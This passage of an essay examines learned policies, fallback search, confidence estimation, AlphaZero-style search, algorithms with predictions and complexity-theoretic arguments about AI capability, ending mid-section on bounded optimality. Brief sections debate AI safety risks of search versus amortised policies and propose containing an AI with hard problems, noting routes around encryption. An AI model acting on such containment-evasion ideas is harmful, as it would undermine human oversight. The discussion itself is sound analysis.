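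Certifying a classifier in this way can be much harder than learning it. A monotone function's output never drops from 1 to 0 when an input bit changes from 0 to 1. Learning monotone functions of *d* random bits ordinarily takes roughly 2^√d time, but Klivans and colleagues prove that learning them with this guarantee takes time exponential in *d*. Ignoring constants in the exponents, at *d* = 100 that is about a thousand steps compared with 10³⁰.

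Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that rejecting a whole collection of inputs and judging them one at a time are equivalent tasks if the training distribution can be anything. Both are therefore probably intractable even for halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The task becomes tractable for halfspaces if the learner may ask for the correct labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the new ones. A system with a reliable search procedure could supply those labels by running one search for each.

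Other recent work still assumes a simple training distribution but handles more complicated rules. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) look for polynomials whose average is much higher on the new inputs than on the training inputs, and refuse the inputs on which those polynomials are highest. When the training inputs are uniformly random bits, this gives the first quasipolynomial-time method for DNF formulas, which are lists of conditions joined by "or". *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the whole-collection guarantee to neural networks of constant depth. Nobody has shown that the text used to train language models satisfies assumptions of this kind.

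### Checking the answer

A trigger can check the policy's answer instead of determining whether the input is familiar. This works well for NP problems, because proposed solutions are quick to check. But many answers also imply that something does not exist, which is much harder to check.

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| This assignment satisfies the formula | Substitute the values |
| No assignment satisfies the formula | No short proof in general, unless NP = coNP |
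| This round trip is at most 500 km long | Add up the distances |
| No round trip is shorter than this one | No short proof in general, unless NP = coNP |
| This plan earns at least 0.9 on average | Simulate it many times |
| No plan earns more than 0.9 on average | No short proof in general, unless NP = PSPACE |

A policy that outputs "unsatisfiable" for every formula never fails a check, because it never offers an assignment to check. Unless the system searches for solutions itself, it can't distinguish this policy from a perfect one that has received only unsatisfiable formulas. In the bet that decides SAT, a satisfying assignment proves that declining is right, but accepting is right only if no such assignment exists, so the system can check a refusal that comes with an assignment but can't check an acceptance.

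Choosing the action that the ideal rule would choose always involves a claim of the harder kind, namely that no other action is better. Simulation can settle this claim when there are only a few actions, but not when each action is a long plan.

Sometimes a quick calculation limits how much better the best answer could be. Removing one leg from a round trip leaves a set of links that still connects all the cities, so no round trip is shorter than the shortest such set, which is easy to compute. If the policy proposes a trip of 510 km and the shortest set of links is 480 km, the trip is at most 6.25% longer than the best one. A trigger could accept any answer within 10% of such a limit and start a search otherwise. A wider gap wouldn't show that the answer was bad, because the shortest set of links may be much shorter than the best trip.

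### Uncertainty in the policy

If neither the input nor the answer shows whether the input lies outside what the policy was trained for, the policy's own behaviour may help. Developers can train several networks, or sample several answers from one language model, and start a search when the answers disagree. Suppose each of five networks is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong on only one question in 100,000. But if they have all learned the same shortcut from the same data, they are all wrong on the same 10% of questions and never disagree. Llama 4 classified all of Verma's random formulas as satisfiable, so sampling more answers would have revealed little.

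A model can also output an estimated probability that it will succeed at a task. These estimates are *calibrated* if they match actual success rates, so that the model succeeds at 80% of the tasks with an estimate of 80%. They *discriminate* if they are higher for successes than for failures. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of models performing tasks in a computer terminal, measures overconfidence as the average estimate minus the actual success rate. It also uses the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).

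The table compares two imaginary models that each succeed on half of their tasks.

| Stated probability on successes | On failures | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.185 |

Both models are badly overconfident, but a system that starts a search whenever the stated probability is below 0.7 would catch every failure of the model in the bottom row and none of the other model's failures. Discrimination matters more than calibration for triggering a search, because developers can compensate for overconfidence by moving the threshold.

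Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every language model they tested was overconfident, but that most could predict better than chance which tasks they would succeed at. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting this, except among Claude models. Several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps, which is when a fallback would be most useful. The models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, so their poor decisions came mainly from poor estimates.

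Asking a model directly may not be the best way to tell whether an input lies outside what it was trained for. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' ratings of their own skill at a described task were comparatively unreliable. Their answers to individual questions were more useful, because in many tasks models were more accurate when they gave probabilities close to 0 or 1. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that a weighted sum of the network's internal values just before it starts to write, fitted to past results, could predict success on mathematics and programming problems. A system could therefore send a difficult question elsewhere before generating an answer.

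Training can also improve stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for stating probabilities that matched the eventual outcomes. The model learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without getting worse at them, but it did not learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail. A system can therefore use these probabilities to decide which tasks need a search, but not which attempts to abandon. The clearest results come from a fairly small model (seven billion parameters) in two text-based environments, and results from a third environment were inconclusive.

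All of these estimates come from trained functions, so they may also fail on unfamiliar inputs. KataGo, for example, usually rated its win as almost certain until just before it lost its ring of stones.

### A workflow for amortised Bayesian inference

Statisticians have built a fallback that combines several of these tests. They want to infer a model's hidden parameters θ from a dataset *y*. The standard method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), takes a long random walk through the possible values of θ, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The amortised alternative trains a network q(θ | y) on simulated datasets to produce draws of θ almost instantly.

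*Amortized Bayesian Workflow (Extended Abstract)* (Schmitt, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the network's draws when they pass a test and slower methods when they don't. The full version, *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024), appeared in a journal in 2026.

Before using the network, the researchers test it on simulated datasets whose true θ they know. If the network is calibrated, the true value is equally likely to have any rank among the network's draws. A network that ignores the data and draws from the prior can pass this test, so they also check that its estimates follow the true values.

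Each real dataset then goes through up to three steps.

1. **Is the dataset familiar?** A short list of summary statistics s(y) describes the dataset. Its Mahalanobis distance from the training data is D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)), where μ is the mean of the training statistics and Σ is their covariance. With one statistic, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If *D* is no larger than the 95th percentile of the training distances, the workflow accepts the network's draws.
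2. **Can reweighting correct the draws?** Each draw from a flagged dataset gets the weight p(y | θ) p(θ) / q(θ | y), which is proportional to the true posterior divided by the network's estimate of it. If the network is exactly right, all the weights are equal. A statistic called Pareto k̂ measures how extreme the largest weights are, and the workflow accepts the reweighted draws if k̂ is at most 0.7. Above that, a reliable correction soon requires an impractical number of draws.
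3. **Has the slower sampler converged?** The remaining datasets go to MCMC, with many random walks that start from the network's draws. A statistic called nested R̂ compares the variation between groups of walks with the variation within them. The workflow accepts the result if R̂ is below 1.01.

The table shows how many datasets the workflow accepted at each step, and how much faster it was than running MCMC on every dataset.

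| Problem | Datasets | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Unresolved | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 5 times |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 120 times |
| Mouse perception | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 60 times |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 15 times |

Together, the four problems took about half a day instead of ten days. The 2024 abstract reported a 90-fold speed-up on 1,000 extreme-value datasets, far more than the full paper reported for the same kind of task, so the speed-up evidently depends on how the comparison is set up.

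The yes-or-no datasets came from the same distribution as the training data, so all 481 flags in step 1 were false alarms, a rate close to the 5% that the threshold allows. Step 2 cleared 425 of them at about 0.06 seconds per accepted dataset, compared with 4 seconds for MCMC. A fast second test can therefore avoid most of the computing time that false alarms would add. The extreme-value datasets came from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training, and step 1 flagged nearly half of them. For human decisions, 4.5% of the datasets reached MCMC but took 80% of the total time.

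Step 2 checks the answer but can't prove it right. In the bet that decides SAT, suppose the formula has one solution and the network always draws "*w* is true" with random values for the coins. Every draw then has the same weight, so no weight looks extreme, even though the true posterior probability of *w* is below 2⁻ⁿ. The weights reveal errors only in regions that the draws reach. Li and colleagues reduce this risk with a training objective that tends to spread the draws too widely rather than leave regions out.

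Step 1 also misses some failures. Li and colleagues found that some datasets close to the training data still got poor draws, and they recommend sending every dataset through step 2 when accuracy is especially important. Step 2 requires a formula for p(y | θ), which many scientific simulators lack. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) finds that inference from simulations alone can give overconfident posteriors, and that it is least reliable when nobody can test the approximation.

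## What does explicit search recover when the learned policy fails?

In the statisticians' workflow, a slow sampler took over when the network's draws failed their tests, but it started from those draws. Similarly, strong game-playing programs use a learned policy to suggest where to search.

### One step of a guided search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go, consists of a neural network and a tree search. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move, called its prior, and a value between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win). The search then runs many simulations. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) divides each simulation into three steps.

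1. Go down the tree of moves from the current position, always choosing the move with the highest score, until the simulation reaches a new position.
2. Add that position to the tree and run the network on it.
3. Go back up the path, adding one visit to each move and including the new value in its average.

The score of move *a* in position *x* is

Q(x, a) + c π(a | x) √N / (1 + n(x, a)),

where Q is the average value of the simulations that chose *a*, π is the prior, n is the number of visits to *a*, N is the total number of visits to all moves from *x*, and *c* is a constant. The table shows a position with three moves after 16 simulations, with *c* = 1.

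| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The search tries B in the next simulation. If it finds a position worth 0.5, B's average rises to (3 × 0.3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.35. If the average stays there, the search also tries B in the following nine simulations, giving B 13 visits to A's 12. In competition the program plays the most visited move, so the search would have changed its choice from A to B. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that the prior's influence shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so running a hundred times as many reduces it to about a tenth.

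Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second, while the champion program Stockfish searched 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. They credit its neural network, which focuses the search on the most promising lines.

### Training on the search's own output

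The visit counts after a search are usually a better guide to good moves than the priors, so they can serve as training targets. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) call this expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The network plays games against itself, a search analyses positions from those games, and the network learns to predict the results. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

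AlphaZero's training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ s(a) log p(a),

plus a penalty on large weights. Here *z* is the result of the game, *v* is the value the network predicted, s(a) is the share of simulations that chose move *a*, and p(a) is its prior. Suppose a longer search of the position in the table gives A, B and C shares of 25%, 70% and 5%. The sum, with its minus sign, is then 1.33 for the old priors and would fall to 0.75 if the network learned to output exactly these shares.

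Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They trained a network to imitate a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. The network alone won 87 of 162 games against that search. When they used the network to guide the same search, the guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games, although running the network halved the search's speed. With twice as many simulations, the plain search won only 56% of games against the original version.

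Expert iteration trains the policy to produce search results on later inputs with little compute. But it improves the policy only on the kinds of position that come up in the training games, which probably explains KataGo's weakness against rings of stones.

### How much search can training replace?

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex to measure how computation in training trades off against computation in play. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation cut the computation needed in play for the same performance by a factor of about 15, until no search was left. Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training, because search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to do so for a whole distribution of positions.

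Whether more training or more search is better depends on how often the policy will be used. Suppose the original training took as much computation as a million searches. Training with ten times the computation adds the equivalent of another nine million searches and saves 14/15 of a search on each later move, so it reduces total computation only after about 9.6 million moves.

Neither training nor search avoids the growth in difficulty as the board gets larger. The training needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each added row and column. If that rate continued, a 19 × 19 board would need about 280 million times as much training as a 9 × 9 board. Neumann and Gros found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) that playing strength grows with training computation in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago.

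In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess without search. The training data were 15 billion move evaluations, each from a 50-millisecond search by Stockfish. The policy plays the legal move it rates highest. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs, possibly because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

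The table gives ratings from a tournament between programs. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. Both programs used 400 simulations per move when they searched.

| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | Not applicable |
| Stockfish, at the setting that supplied the training data | Not applicable | 2711 |

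Ruoss and colleagues warn against comparing programs directly because they differ in training and inputs. But AlphaZero and Leela were each rated with and without search using the same network, and search added 478 Elo points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. A lead of 440 points corresponds to an expected score of about 93%.

Even the transformer needed a small fallback in easily won positions. It rated many moves there as certain wins, so it sometimes switched between winning plans and let the opponent escape defeat. When both the transformer and Stockfish rated the transformer's five best moves above 99%, the program played Stockfish's choice among them.

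### Search in language models

A language model can search by writing a longer answer, as DeepSeek R1 did on 3-SAT formulas. Developers can also sample many answers and take the most common one. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, solved 71.0% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition on a single attempt, and 86.7% when the most common of 64 answers was used, which took 64 times as much computation.

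Voting helps only on questions where the right answer is the model's most common one. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over 65 independent attempts is right about 95% of the time. On a question where the model is right 40% of the time, the same vote is right about 5% of the time, so the extra computation makes the result worse.

Calling another program can help far more. On Koplow and colleagues' task with 127 known terms, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always failed without code and always succeeded with it. The remaining risk is that the model will mistranslate the problem. If it drops one "not" while writing a formula for a SAT solver, the solver will correctly solve a different problem.

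Some systems also adjust how much computation they use for each question. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. If a reasoned answer takes 20 times as much computation as a quick one and 10% of questions need it, perfect routing reduces the average from 20 times the computation of a quick answer to 2.9 times. But the router is also a learned policy and can misclassify how hard a question is. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped routing automatically for users of its free and cheapest plans and gave them the fast model by default.

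### Advice that may be wrong

Researchers study algorithms with predictions to learn how a system can benefit from a learned policy's advice and still limit the damage when the advice is bad. In the standard example, a skier can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for *b* units, without knowing how long the season will last. A system with a fallback can face the same choice. It can keep running a quick search that might succeed at any moment, or use a fixed amount of computation on a slow method that is certain to finish.

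If buying skis costs as much as renting them for *b* days, a skier with no prediction of the season's length can rent for *b* − 1 days and buy on day *b*. This never costs more than twice the least the skier could have spent. If the skier simply trusts a prediction, there is no such limit on the cost. When *b* = 100, a skier who expects a 30-day season and keeps renting for 1,000 days pays ten times the minimum.

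*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first published in 2018) gives a rule with a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the prediction. If the predicted season is at least *b* days long, the skier buys on day λb. Otherwise the skier waits until day b/λ to buy. The skier pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost if the prediction is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times that cost however wrong it is.

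For λ = 0.5 these limits are 1.5 and 3. The table shows four seasons with *b* = 100.

| Predicted days | Actual days | Day of purchase | Cost | Best possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 50 | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| 30 | 30 | Never | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| 30 | 200 | 200 | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

Kumar and colleagues also prove a limit on the ratio that rises gradually with the size of the error, so small errors do less harm. With λ = 0.5 and a best possible cost of 100, a prediction that is off by ten days can raise the ratio to at most 1.7.

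Trusting the predictions more, by choosing a smaller λ, pays off only if they are right more often. If the ratio were always at its limit, the rule with λ = 0.5 would beat the guarantee of 2 on average only if the predictions were right more than two thirds of the time. With λ = 0.1, the limits are 1.1 when the prediction is right and 11 when it is wrong, so the predictions would have to be right about 91% of the time. *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (2022) shows that a system that faces many such choices can often learn a good value of λ from experience.

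No deterministic rule has a better pair of limits when *b* is large, as Wei and Zhang (2020) show with a short proof in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*. To stay within 1 + λ when a prediction of a long season is right, the skier must buy by about day λb. If the season ends that day, the skier has paid about b + λb, while renting throughout would have cost λb, so the ratio is 1 + 1/λ. Choosing the purchase day at random improves the limits for λ = 0.5 to about 1.27 and 2.54 on average, and Wei and Zhang prove that this trade-off is also optimal.

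The skier has to act before finding out whether the advice is right, but a system that can check an answer first loses very little time to bad advice. If a policy proposes an assignment for a SAT formula in a millisecond, the system can test it and start an hour-long search only if the assignment fails, so bad advice wastes little more than a millisecond.

Advice can also improve approximate answers to NP-hard problems. In MaxCut, the task is to split the nodes of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast algorithm can guarantee about 88% of the maximum, and *Improved Approximations for Hard Graph Problems using Predictions* (2025) notes that this is the best possible if two conjectures, P ≠ NP and Unique Games, are both true. According to *Learning Augmented Exact Exponential Algorithms* (2026), a 2024 result shows that an algorithm can beat this limit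 if it receives predictions of each node's group that are only slightly more accurate than coin tosses. So no fast policy can supply such predictions for every network unless one of the conjectures is false. The advice has to come from elsewhere, such as a slow solver's earlier results on similar networks.

### Late answers and missing answers

Switching to search helps most on inputs that are easy for a solver but that the policy never learned to handle, and on inputs small enough to search completely. It doesn't make an intractable problem tractable, so on the remaining inputs the system answers late or not at all, as in most of GPT-5's runs on 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables.

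Neither a longer time limit nor a larger network adds much when the work grows exponentially. In optimisation problems, the search can still return the best candidate it has found when time runs out, though without evidence of how close that candidate is to the optimum. Returning "don't know" may also be safer than a wrong answer, but only if the decision can wait, which it can't when a self-driving car has left the road.

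### Errors that search inherits

A search guided by a network can overlook a move if the network gives it a low prior probability. Suppose the other moves in a position have an average value of 0.1, the exploration constant *c* is 1, and unvisited moves start with a value of 0. A move with a prior of 0.01 gets its first visit after about 250 simulations, but one with a prior of 0.0001 needs about a million. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors to encourage exploration.

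Averaging the network's value estimates over many positions cancels independent errors, but not errors that the positions share. If the network overrates every position with a certain weakness by 0.5, the average over those positions will also be 0.5 too high, however many the search examines. KataGo lost most games to its ring-building opponent even when it searched ten million positions per move.

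Picking the plan with the highest estimated value tends to select one that is overestimated. Suppose a system generates 100 plans that are all worth 0, and a learned value function scores them with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 plans it will be about 3.9, so more search raises the top score without producing a better plan. A solver that tests assignments against the formula itself avoids this problem because its objective is exact.

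### Deciding how long to search

In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treat each further computation as an action with its own expected utility. A computation is valuable only if it might change the agent's choice. Suppose action A is worth 5 units, and B is worth 8 with probability 0.2 and 3 with probability 0.8, an average of 4. Without more search, the agent picks A. A search that reveals B's true value has a 0.2 chance of letting the agent switch to B and gain 3 units. The search is therefore worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units, and the agent should do it only if the delay loses less than that. If B were worth either 4.5 or 3.5, the search would be worth nothing, because the agent would pick A either way.

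Applying this rule perfectly usually takes too much computation, because the agent would have to plan over every possible sequence of computations, which can be harder than the original problem. Russell and Wefald therefore propose estimating the value of one computation at a time, as if the agent had to act right after it. This shortcut can stop a search too early. Suppose A is worth 5 and B is worth 3 on average, and each of two unknown facts raises or lowers B's value by 1.5 with equal probability. Learning one fact brings B to at most 4.5, which is still below A, so neither fact seems worth learning. Learning both is worth 0.25 units, because a quarter of the time B turns out to be worth 6, which is 1 more than A.

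A router like ChatGPT's avoids this calculation by learning from past questions how much search to allow, so its choices are least reliable on unfamiliar questions.

### Does search make a system less predictable?

Some writers on AI safety argue that explicit search and amortised policies carry different risks. With enough computation, a search can find actions unlike anything the system has done before. It is limited mainly by the time needed to explore an exponentially growing tree, so its safety depends above all on the objective. An amortised policy, on this view, tends to stay close to the behaviour in its training data. If those data contain little dangerous behaviour, more computation should make the policy imitate them more accurately, and the main risk is that it will generalise badly. They expect advanced systems to combine the two methods but rely mainly on amortisation, because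 it needs much less computation.

Critics reply that almost any task can be described as modelling a distribution, including imitating a highly capable planner, so the description doesn't make a policy safe. They also object that a network might learn to search internally. Supporters of the argument answer that a single pass through a network has a fixed length and no loops, which makes powerful internal search difficult. The critics doubt that anyone knows what such a search requires, and point out that a language model can loop by reading back the text it writes. Others add that a policy can appear to pursue a goal without searching.

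Another objection is that in reinforcement learning, developers spend much of their extra computation on generating new experience. If exploration reaches a dangerous strategy that earns a high reward, the policy will learn it, and removing all such strategies from the data could be as hard as removing them from a search. Critics also question whether developers can predict a policy's behavior on unfamiliar inputs, since the known trends in how performance improves with scale come mostly from familiar ones.

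Expert iteration supports the critics on one point. AlphaZero began with random moves, and each round of search found better ones that the network then learned to play without search. Because the training data kept changing, staying close to it did not keep the policy close to its original behaviour. The distinction is more useful for a finished system with fixed weights. Developers mostly test such a system's policy on familiar inputs, but a fallback switches to search on unfamiliar ones, where they have the least evidence about what the system will choose. They therefore need to test the search and its objective separately on unfamiliar inputs.

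## How much does it cost a capable agent to miss the ideal on some inputs?

An agent's expected loss depends on how often it errs and how much it loses each time. An agent that chooses wrongly once in 10,000 decisions and loses 50 units each time loses an average of 0.005 units per decision. If P ≠ NP, a fast agent can't avoid every error on an NP-hard problem, but its errors may range from rare and minor to frequent and severe. Writers on AI disagree widely about which to expect.

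### Does intractability keep AI weak?

The technologist Ramez Naam argued that an AI could not improve itself explosively, because most interesting problems become disproportionately harder as they grow. He calculated that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence rose with the square of that intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its builders could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replies that the AI could just copy itself, and lists the assumptions that arguments like Naam's need.

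1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or harder.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems earns only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern considers all five questionable or false. The hardness results concern exact answers to every instance, which an agent often doesn't need. By 2007, programs had found a round trip through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot that sees poorly follows lines or barcodes on the floor.

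Gwern's reply to the third assumption is that two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ enormously in speed and hardware. This is a good reply for problems with polynomial-time methods. If a method takes n³ steps, a computer that is a million times faster can handle inputs 100 times longer in the same time. But if it takes 2ⁿ steps, the faster computer can handle only about 20 more variables, so the third assumption is roughly right for problems that require exponential search.

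Gwern replies to the last two assumptions that small advantages add up, especially in competition. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882. The difference implies an expected score of 94% for Komodo. If we treat this as its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Even a player who wins 55% of games would win a 1,001-game series about 99.9% of the time.

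This calculation assumes that the stronger player's errors stay as rare as before. But an opponent who knows which positions cause them can make them common, as KataGo's opponents did once they had learned the ring strategy.

Gwern quotes Aaronson's observation that P ≠ NP would probably restrict human brains as much as computers, and that robots could defeat us without solving NP-hard problems quickly. They would only need heuristics that were better than ours, even if still imperfect.

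### Is complexity theory irrelevant to AI?

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, claiming that complexity theory implies nothing practical about the limits of AI or human capabilities. An NP-hardness result rules out a fast method for arbitrary instances, but an agent may exploit regularities in its particular instance, accept an approximation, or find a way to avoid the problem. The post therefore calls it somewhat misleading to object that ideal utility maximisation is intractable, since the objector still has to explain why this would limit a real agent.

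In the comments, the post's author expects that some encryption will resist even a superintelligence, but doubts that this matters much, because an AI that could take a computer and its owner apart would not need the owner's encryption keys. The author also notes that people design engines and computer chips, even though blind trial and error would take far too long.

Encryption is a substantial exception, because banks and governments depend on codes that nobody can feasibly break. Complexity theorists can add that other problems are hard in practice for the reasons the theory gives. For example, most versions of airline scheduling are NP-hard, and airlines spend heavily on programs that probably don't find the best schedule. A better program can still beat its rivals without coming close to the optimum. So an advanced AI may outperform people on such problems, but it would be a mistake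 to model it as always finding the best plan.

People's reactions to a plan may also be hard to predict because they are chaotic, meaning that small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the errors double every day, forecasting twenty days further ahead requires measurements about a million times more precise, however fast the computer is. Gwern, drawing on a remark about the weather attributed to John von Neumann, answers that an agent can try to control what it can't predict. This works only where the agent has enough influence over the system.

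*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, treats the same theory as reassuring. It argues that any AI faces hard problems, just as we do, and that engineers who want to contain an AI should build the barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do.

Agents that share a limit can still differ greatly in ability. Two agents can both fall short of perfect play in Go while one beats the other every game. Using hard problems to contain a capable agent also requires problems that are hard on average and easy to generate. P ≠ NP alone doesn't guarantee that such problems exist, as Impagliazzo's hypothetical worlds Heuristica and Pessiland illustrate. Even unbreakable encryption protects only the messages. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency gets around encryption by stealing keys, planting hardware and tapping cables.

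### Why protein folding is not a counterexample

One of Naam's examples of a hard problem was protein folding, which AI systems have since learned to predict well. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a simplified version of the problem called the HP model, each amino acid either repels water (H) or doesn't (P), and the chain lies on the points of a grid. The best fold has the most pairs of H's that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain. For example, the chain HPPH has no such pairs when it is straight and one when it bends into a square.

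Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding a protein's best fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard. A chain of 100 amino acids has more than 10⁶⁶ possible shapes on such a grid. But in a 2020 competition, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the backbone of a typical protein with an error of about one ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre.

Berger and Leighton's proof concerns finding the best fold for any possible chain, including chains built to encode other hard problems. AlphaFold's task is different, since it predicts approximate shapes for proteins that mostly come from living things. Evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably in a reasonable time, because a cell can't use a protein that folds too slowly.

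AlphaFold's training data also included structures that experimenters had measured, well over 100,000 of them. Physical processes had already folded those chains, so AlphaFold didn't have to do that work. AlphaFold compares a protein with related ones from other species, because two positions that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded shape. Its developers reported that accuracy fell substantially when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

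Protein folding therefore supports Gwern's point that a hardness proof for a general problem poorly predicts performance on natural instances. But if P ≠ NP, the proof still implies that AlphaFold, or any other fast program, must fail on some chains in the HP model.

### What the mathematics benchmarks measure

Finding proofs is also intractable in general. For typical formal systems, deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols is NP-complete. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, whose hardest problems, Tier 4, can take a specialist several days. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and then solved the last problem that had defeated every model,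 and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

In between, the problem set changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. The revision can't account for most of the rise. In January 2026 the record was 15 of the 48 private problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Even if that model had failed all 19 faulty problems and would have solved the 12 corrected ones, it would have scored 27 of 41, or 66%, on the revised set. OpenAI, which built Astra, also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

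Models did far worse on open problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in total, at a cost of more than $220,000.

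These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A model also gets no credit for partial progress when its budget runs out.

Within two months, by 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that announced successes are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. For the October release, OpenAI attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so the success rate was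 at most about 18% if each manuscript solves one problem. In January, a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems had shown success rates of 1–2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026).

Problems with known solutions remain much easier for models. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages. The best system solved nine.

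The results on Tier 4 and the open problems show that the range of solvable instances can expand quickly even when the general problem is intractable. Saturating Tier 4 doesn't show that finding proofs has become tractable. All 43 problems had known answers, so their solutions were within human reach, and a fixed set of problems doesn't measure how the work grows with proof length. Nor does a score of 2 out of 68 on the open problems show that the models had reached a limit set by complexity theory. Each open problem is a single question, and it may remain unsolved because its proof is long, because nobody has tried the right combination of known methods, or because no proof exists.

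### Should the ideal itself change?

If no agent can follow the ideal rule on every input, we might want a standard that some agent can meet. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging programs instead of individual actions. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the expected utility when machine *M* runs program *l* in environment *E*. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that can run on *M* has a higher *V* in *E*.

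The table compares two programs on a machine that has one second for each decision. A right answer earns 1 unit and no answer earns 0.

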